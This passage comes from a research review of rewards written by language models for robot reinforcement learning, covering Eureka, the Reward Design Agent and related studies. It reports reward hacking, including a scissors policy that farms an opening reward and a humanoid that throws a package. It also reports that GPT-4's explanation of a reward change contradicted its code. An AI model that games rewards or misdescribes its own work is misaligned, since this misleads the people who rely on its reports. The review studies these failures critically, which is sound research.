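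The second example, for the hand that turns an object, has a correlation of −0.26 and a normalised score of 1.45. Its code appears to contain mistakes. It multiplies the object's and the target's quaternions to get a number $q$, which is 1 or −1 when the orientations match and 0 when they are 180 degrees apart. The orientation term, $e^{-0.5\min(q,\,1-q)}$, equals 1.65 at $q = -1$ but only 1 at both $q = 1$ and $q = 0$, so one form of a perfect match gets no more reward than the worst possible orientation.

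The fingertip term is also odd, because a fingertip 5 centimetres from the object's centre scores only 0.61, while one more than 10 centimetres away scores 1, although a separate penalty of 0.5 applies if any fingertip is that far out. The reward beat the expert's, but a lucky mistake seems at least as likely to explain this as a new design principle.

### Starting from an expert's reward

In another experiment, Ma and colleagues replaced the output of Eureka's first round with the expert's reward and let the search continue. They tested this on several two-handed tasks, including some where the expert's reward was poor. On all of them, the resulting reward was better than both the expert's reward and the one from an ordinary Eureka search.

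They suggest that people generally know which variables matter but are worse at combining them into a reward. If so, this counts against the idea that language models uncover considerations people miss, because the model would be contributing a better formula for considerations the expert had already listed.

The published revision for the kettle task fits this hypothesis. Both versions use the same three distances, in metres: from the right hand to the kettle, from the left hand to the bucket, and from the spout to the bucket ($d$). Once both hands are close to their handles, the expert's reward adds $0.5 - 2d$ and the revised one adds $5(1 - 2d)$.

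The expert's reward drops by 0.1 when both hands come within range while the spout is 30 centimetres away, so it penalises the robot for finishing the first stage. The revised reward rises by 2 at that point. Success rose from 11% to 91%.

A second example, in which two hands throw and catch an object, is less reassuring. With $d$ as the object's distance from its goal and $\theta$ as its rotation error, the two rewards are

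$$\text{expert: } e^{-10d - 0.2\theta} \qquad \text{revised: } e^{-12.5d - 0.1\theta}$$

GPT-4's explanation described the change as making the reward more sensitive to rotation, but its code halved the weight on rotation. Success was 33% with the expert's reward and 64% with Eureka's. The task metric checks only whether the object is within 3 centimetres of its goal, so the score would not show a loss of orientation. If the expert had cared about orientation for its own sake, the search would have weakened a preference in the human-written reward.

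The experiment doesn't isolate the hypothesis, because the search got the expert's formula as well as the variables. A cleaner test would give the model only a list of the expert's variables and compare the result with an ordinary search.

### A preference missing from the task metric

The task metric for Eureka's running humanoid is forward progress, so a natural run and an ugly one at the same speed score the same. Ma and colleagues therefore trained another humanoid using a person's comments instead of the automatic reflection.

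The first policy moved forward in squat jumps, and the person asked for running. The second alternated its legs but kept its torso so low that the person compared the gait to a duck walk. The third hopped on one foot. After the fourth round, the person noticed that GPT-4 had dropped an earlier penalty for a low torso and asked for it back.

Twenty students who had not worked on the project then watched two videos in random order, one of the final policy refined by comments and one of the best automatic policy. A large majority preferred the refined policy, although its humanoid ran slightly slower.

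This is good evidence of an unstated preference. Most viewers wanted something that forward progress doesn't measure, and they accepted some loss of speed to get it. But the person who wrote the comments identified the problem each time, and GPT-4 turned the comments into code. The study also compared only one pair of policies and left out the expert's reward, so it can't show whether that reward already accounted for posture.

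In this experiment, GPT-4's first draft penalised energy use, joints at their limits and falling. The function's inputs already included settings named for all three, but a reader could easily mistake the penalties for discoveries by GPT-4 because the task description doesn't mention them.

Labels can also be misleading. One term is supposed to penalise the robot when both feet are off the ground, but going by the order of the values in the environment's code, it uses two joint forces, not the foot sensors, which come later in the list. Another term, for "alternating leg movements", rewards the difference between two joint positions, so a robot can get the reward by holding the joints apart without alternating its legs.

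### The Reward Design Agent

In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) replace the human viewer with GPT-5. They criticise Eureka for relying on coarse signals such as success rates and reward statistics, because two policies with quite different faults can score the same on these measures.

The RDA system first has GPT-5 divide an instruction into subtasks and write several rewards, each a weighted sum with a term for every subtask. RDA trains a policy on each reward. GPT-5 then looks at images from three episodes per policy, together with the reward values, and scores every subtask as 0, 0.5 or 1 with an explanation. RDA keeps the reward with the best average score. GPT-5 can reword one subtask that led to unintended behaviour, and it revises the reward to correct the main fault. The search runs for five rounds with four or eight candidates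 in each.

In one example, the instruction is for a humanoid to walk to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a goal. Under an early policy, the robot leaned its torso against the package. GPT-5 scored the hand-contact subtask 0.5 and rewrote the code to multiply the reward for forward motion by the lower of the two hands' contact scores. If one hand scores 0.9 and the other 0.1, the robot now keeps a tenth of that reward, whereas multiplying by the average score would let it keep half.

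That instruction never mentions hands. GPT-5 introduced them when it wrote the subtasks, so this is the closest any of these studies comes to a model finding a preference that nobody had written down. Lee and colleagues treat pushing with both hands as part of the intended behaviour, but they don't report checking this with the benchmark's designers. The general concern about unnatural strategies came from people, since Lee and colleagues' prompt had told GPT-5 to look for them and gave crawling as an example.

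They tested RDA on 12 tabletop tasks from the ManiSkill benchmark and four tasks from HumanoidBench, with three seeds each. Eureka used the same language model and amount of training. Success is the benchmark's own yes-or-no test. To measure alignment, GPT-4.1 watched five videos of each policy and gave each one four ratings for how well it followed the instruction. The table converts these ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

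| Reward | ManiSkill alignment | ManiSkill success | HumanoidBench alignment | HumanoidBench success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Expert, dense | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Sparse | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

The package task best supports the criticism of Eureka. Success was similar, at 1.00 with RDA and 0.95 with Eureka, but alignment was 0.67 with RDA and 0.29 with Eureka, because Eureka's humanoid threw the package to the goal. During RDA's search, the humanoid reached full success when alignment was only about 0.30. Later rounds roughly doubled the alignment, but a search that measured only success would have had no basis for continuing.

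Visual feedback accounts for most of this gain. Adding it to a version of Eureka that reused earlier checkpoints raised average alignment from 0.35 to 0.82 on the package task and a charger-plugging task. Adding subtasks as well raised alignment to 0.84.

The alignment scores have a serious weakness, though. On a basketball task, RDA's policies scored a perfect 1.00 for alignment but never succeeded, even though GPT-4.1 was instructed to give the top rating only to videos in which the robot achieves every goal. Without that task, average alignment on HumanoidBench is 0.60 for RDA and 0.46 for Eureka, a gap of 0.14 instead of 0.23.

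GPT-4.1's judgments may also resemble GPT-5's, since OpenAI made both models, and RDA selects rewards using a similar kind of judgment. Human ratings, like those in the Eureka study, would be more convincing. The comparison also puts the HumanoidBench experts at a disadvantage, because Lee and colleagues wrote the instructions for those tasks after the experts had written their rewards.

### Unwanted aims in generated rewards

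*AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes two overlapping kinds of reward hacking. In the first, the reward function rewards the wrong behavior, and the designer has to change it. In the second, the reward function is reasonable, but the agent exploits a bug or gap in the environment, which the designer has to fix. Extra terms in generated code mainly increase the risk of rewarding the wrong behavior. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that every added shaping term gives the policy something new to exploit, such as the step bonuses behind the reward flooding that Wang and colleagues observed.

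*Causal Reward World Models* describes another case, in which two simulated hands have to open a pair of scissors. A language model added a reward for how open the scissors were. The policy held them slightly open and kept collecting that reward without completing the task.

The same study estimates how common such failures are across 20 two-handed tasks. Policies earned high rewards while failing the task with 10.4% of Eureka's generated rewards and 4.7% of URDP's. Another 21.2% of Eureka's and 12.6% of URDP's gave no useful learning signal, so both reward and success stayed near zero. These figures need an independent check because some of the same researchers developed URDP and the study promotes a third method. The figures also cover generated rewards in general, and those selected by a search should have fewer of these failures because failing the task lowers the score.

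A task metric can detect the scissors problem but not the thrown package, because the package still arrives. Throwing is also harder to classify. If the designers wanted careful handling, the fault is that the reward omits this preference, but if the code also rewarded the package's speed, the fault would instead be an unwanted objective.

### Tests for a discovery claim

The most direct way to find out what a reward term does is to remove it and retrain. A related experiment in *Causal Reward World Models* varied the weights on the terms instead. It tried 30 sets of weights for each of about 140 generated rewards from 14 tasks and trained a policy for every set, 4,200 in all. In one sample, raising only the weight on grasping from 0.15 to 0.5 increased the score from 0.19 to 0.42. Raising the weight on the object's position from 0.2 to 0.5 increased the score from 0.42 to 0.46, but raising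 it further to 0.8 lowered the score to 0.38. Each set of weights had only one run, so the small differences could be due to chance.

The researchers used these runs to estimate which terms affect success. A language model then wrote rewards for six new tasks with the other terms set to zero, and average success was 0.85. When the model instead had to guess which terms mattered from the task description and variable names, average success was 0.09. Reading the code was therefore a poor substitute for retraining, at least with the DeepSeek model they used.

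Removing a term also changes the balance between the rest, so a fair test would retune the remaining weights and use several seeds. If two terms cover the same thing, removing either one alone may have no effect, so the test should also remove both together.

A second test measures the supposed objective directly, with a metric that doesn't come from the generated code. A metric written by the same language model, as in LEARN-Opt, could repeat the reward's mistake. The third test is to ask the designers. The experiments described here partly cover these tests. Wang, Mu and colleagues removed groups of terms from their four-drone reward, and Eureka's researchers asked viewers which run they preferred, but neither group combined all three tests.

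For the drone, suppose a generated reward includes a penalty for sharp turns. Researchers could train ten policies on each of three rewards and get these invented results:

| Reward | Longest delay (s) | Average turn per second |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 14.0 | 42° |
| Generated | 12.0 | 15° |
| Generated, without the turn penalty | 12.1 | 40° |

The turn penalty makes flight smoother but barely affects delay, so the two-second improvement must come from other terms. The penalty would have been an intermediate goal if removing it had raised the delay to 14 seconds. It would have been an unwanted aim if removing it had cut the delay to 10 seconds and the operators did not care about smoothness.

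To test whether smooth flight is an unstated preference, the researchers should ask the drone's operators to list everything they care about before they see the generated reward. The operators should then compare unlabelled recordings of flights with and without the penalty. If they had already listed smoothness, the hand-written reward was incomplete, but they learned nothing new from the generated one. If they prefer the smoother flights but did not list smoothness, and neither the prompt nor the environment's code mentions it, the generated reward includes a preference they had overlooked.
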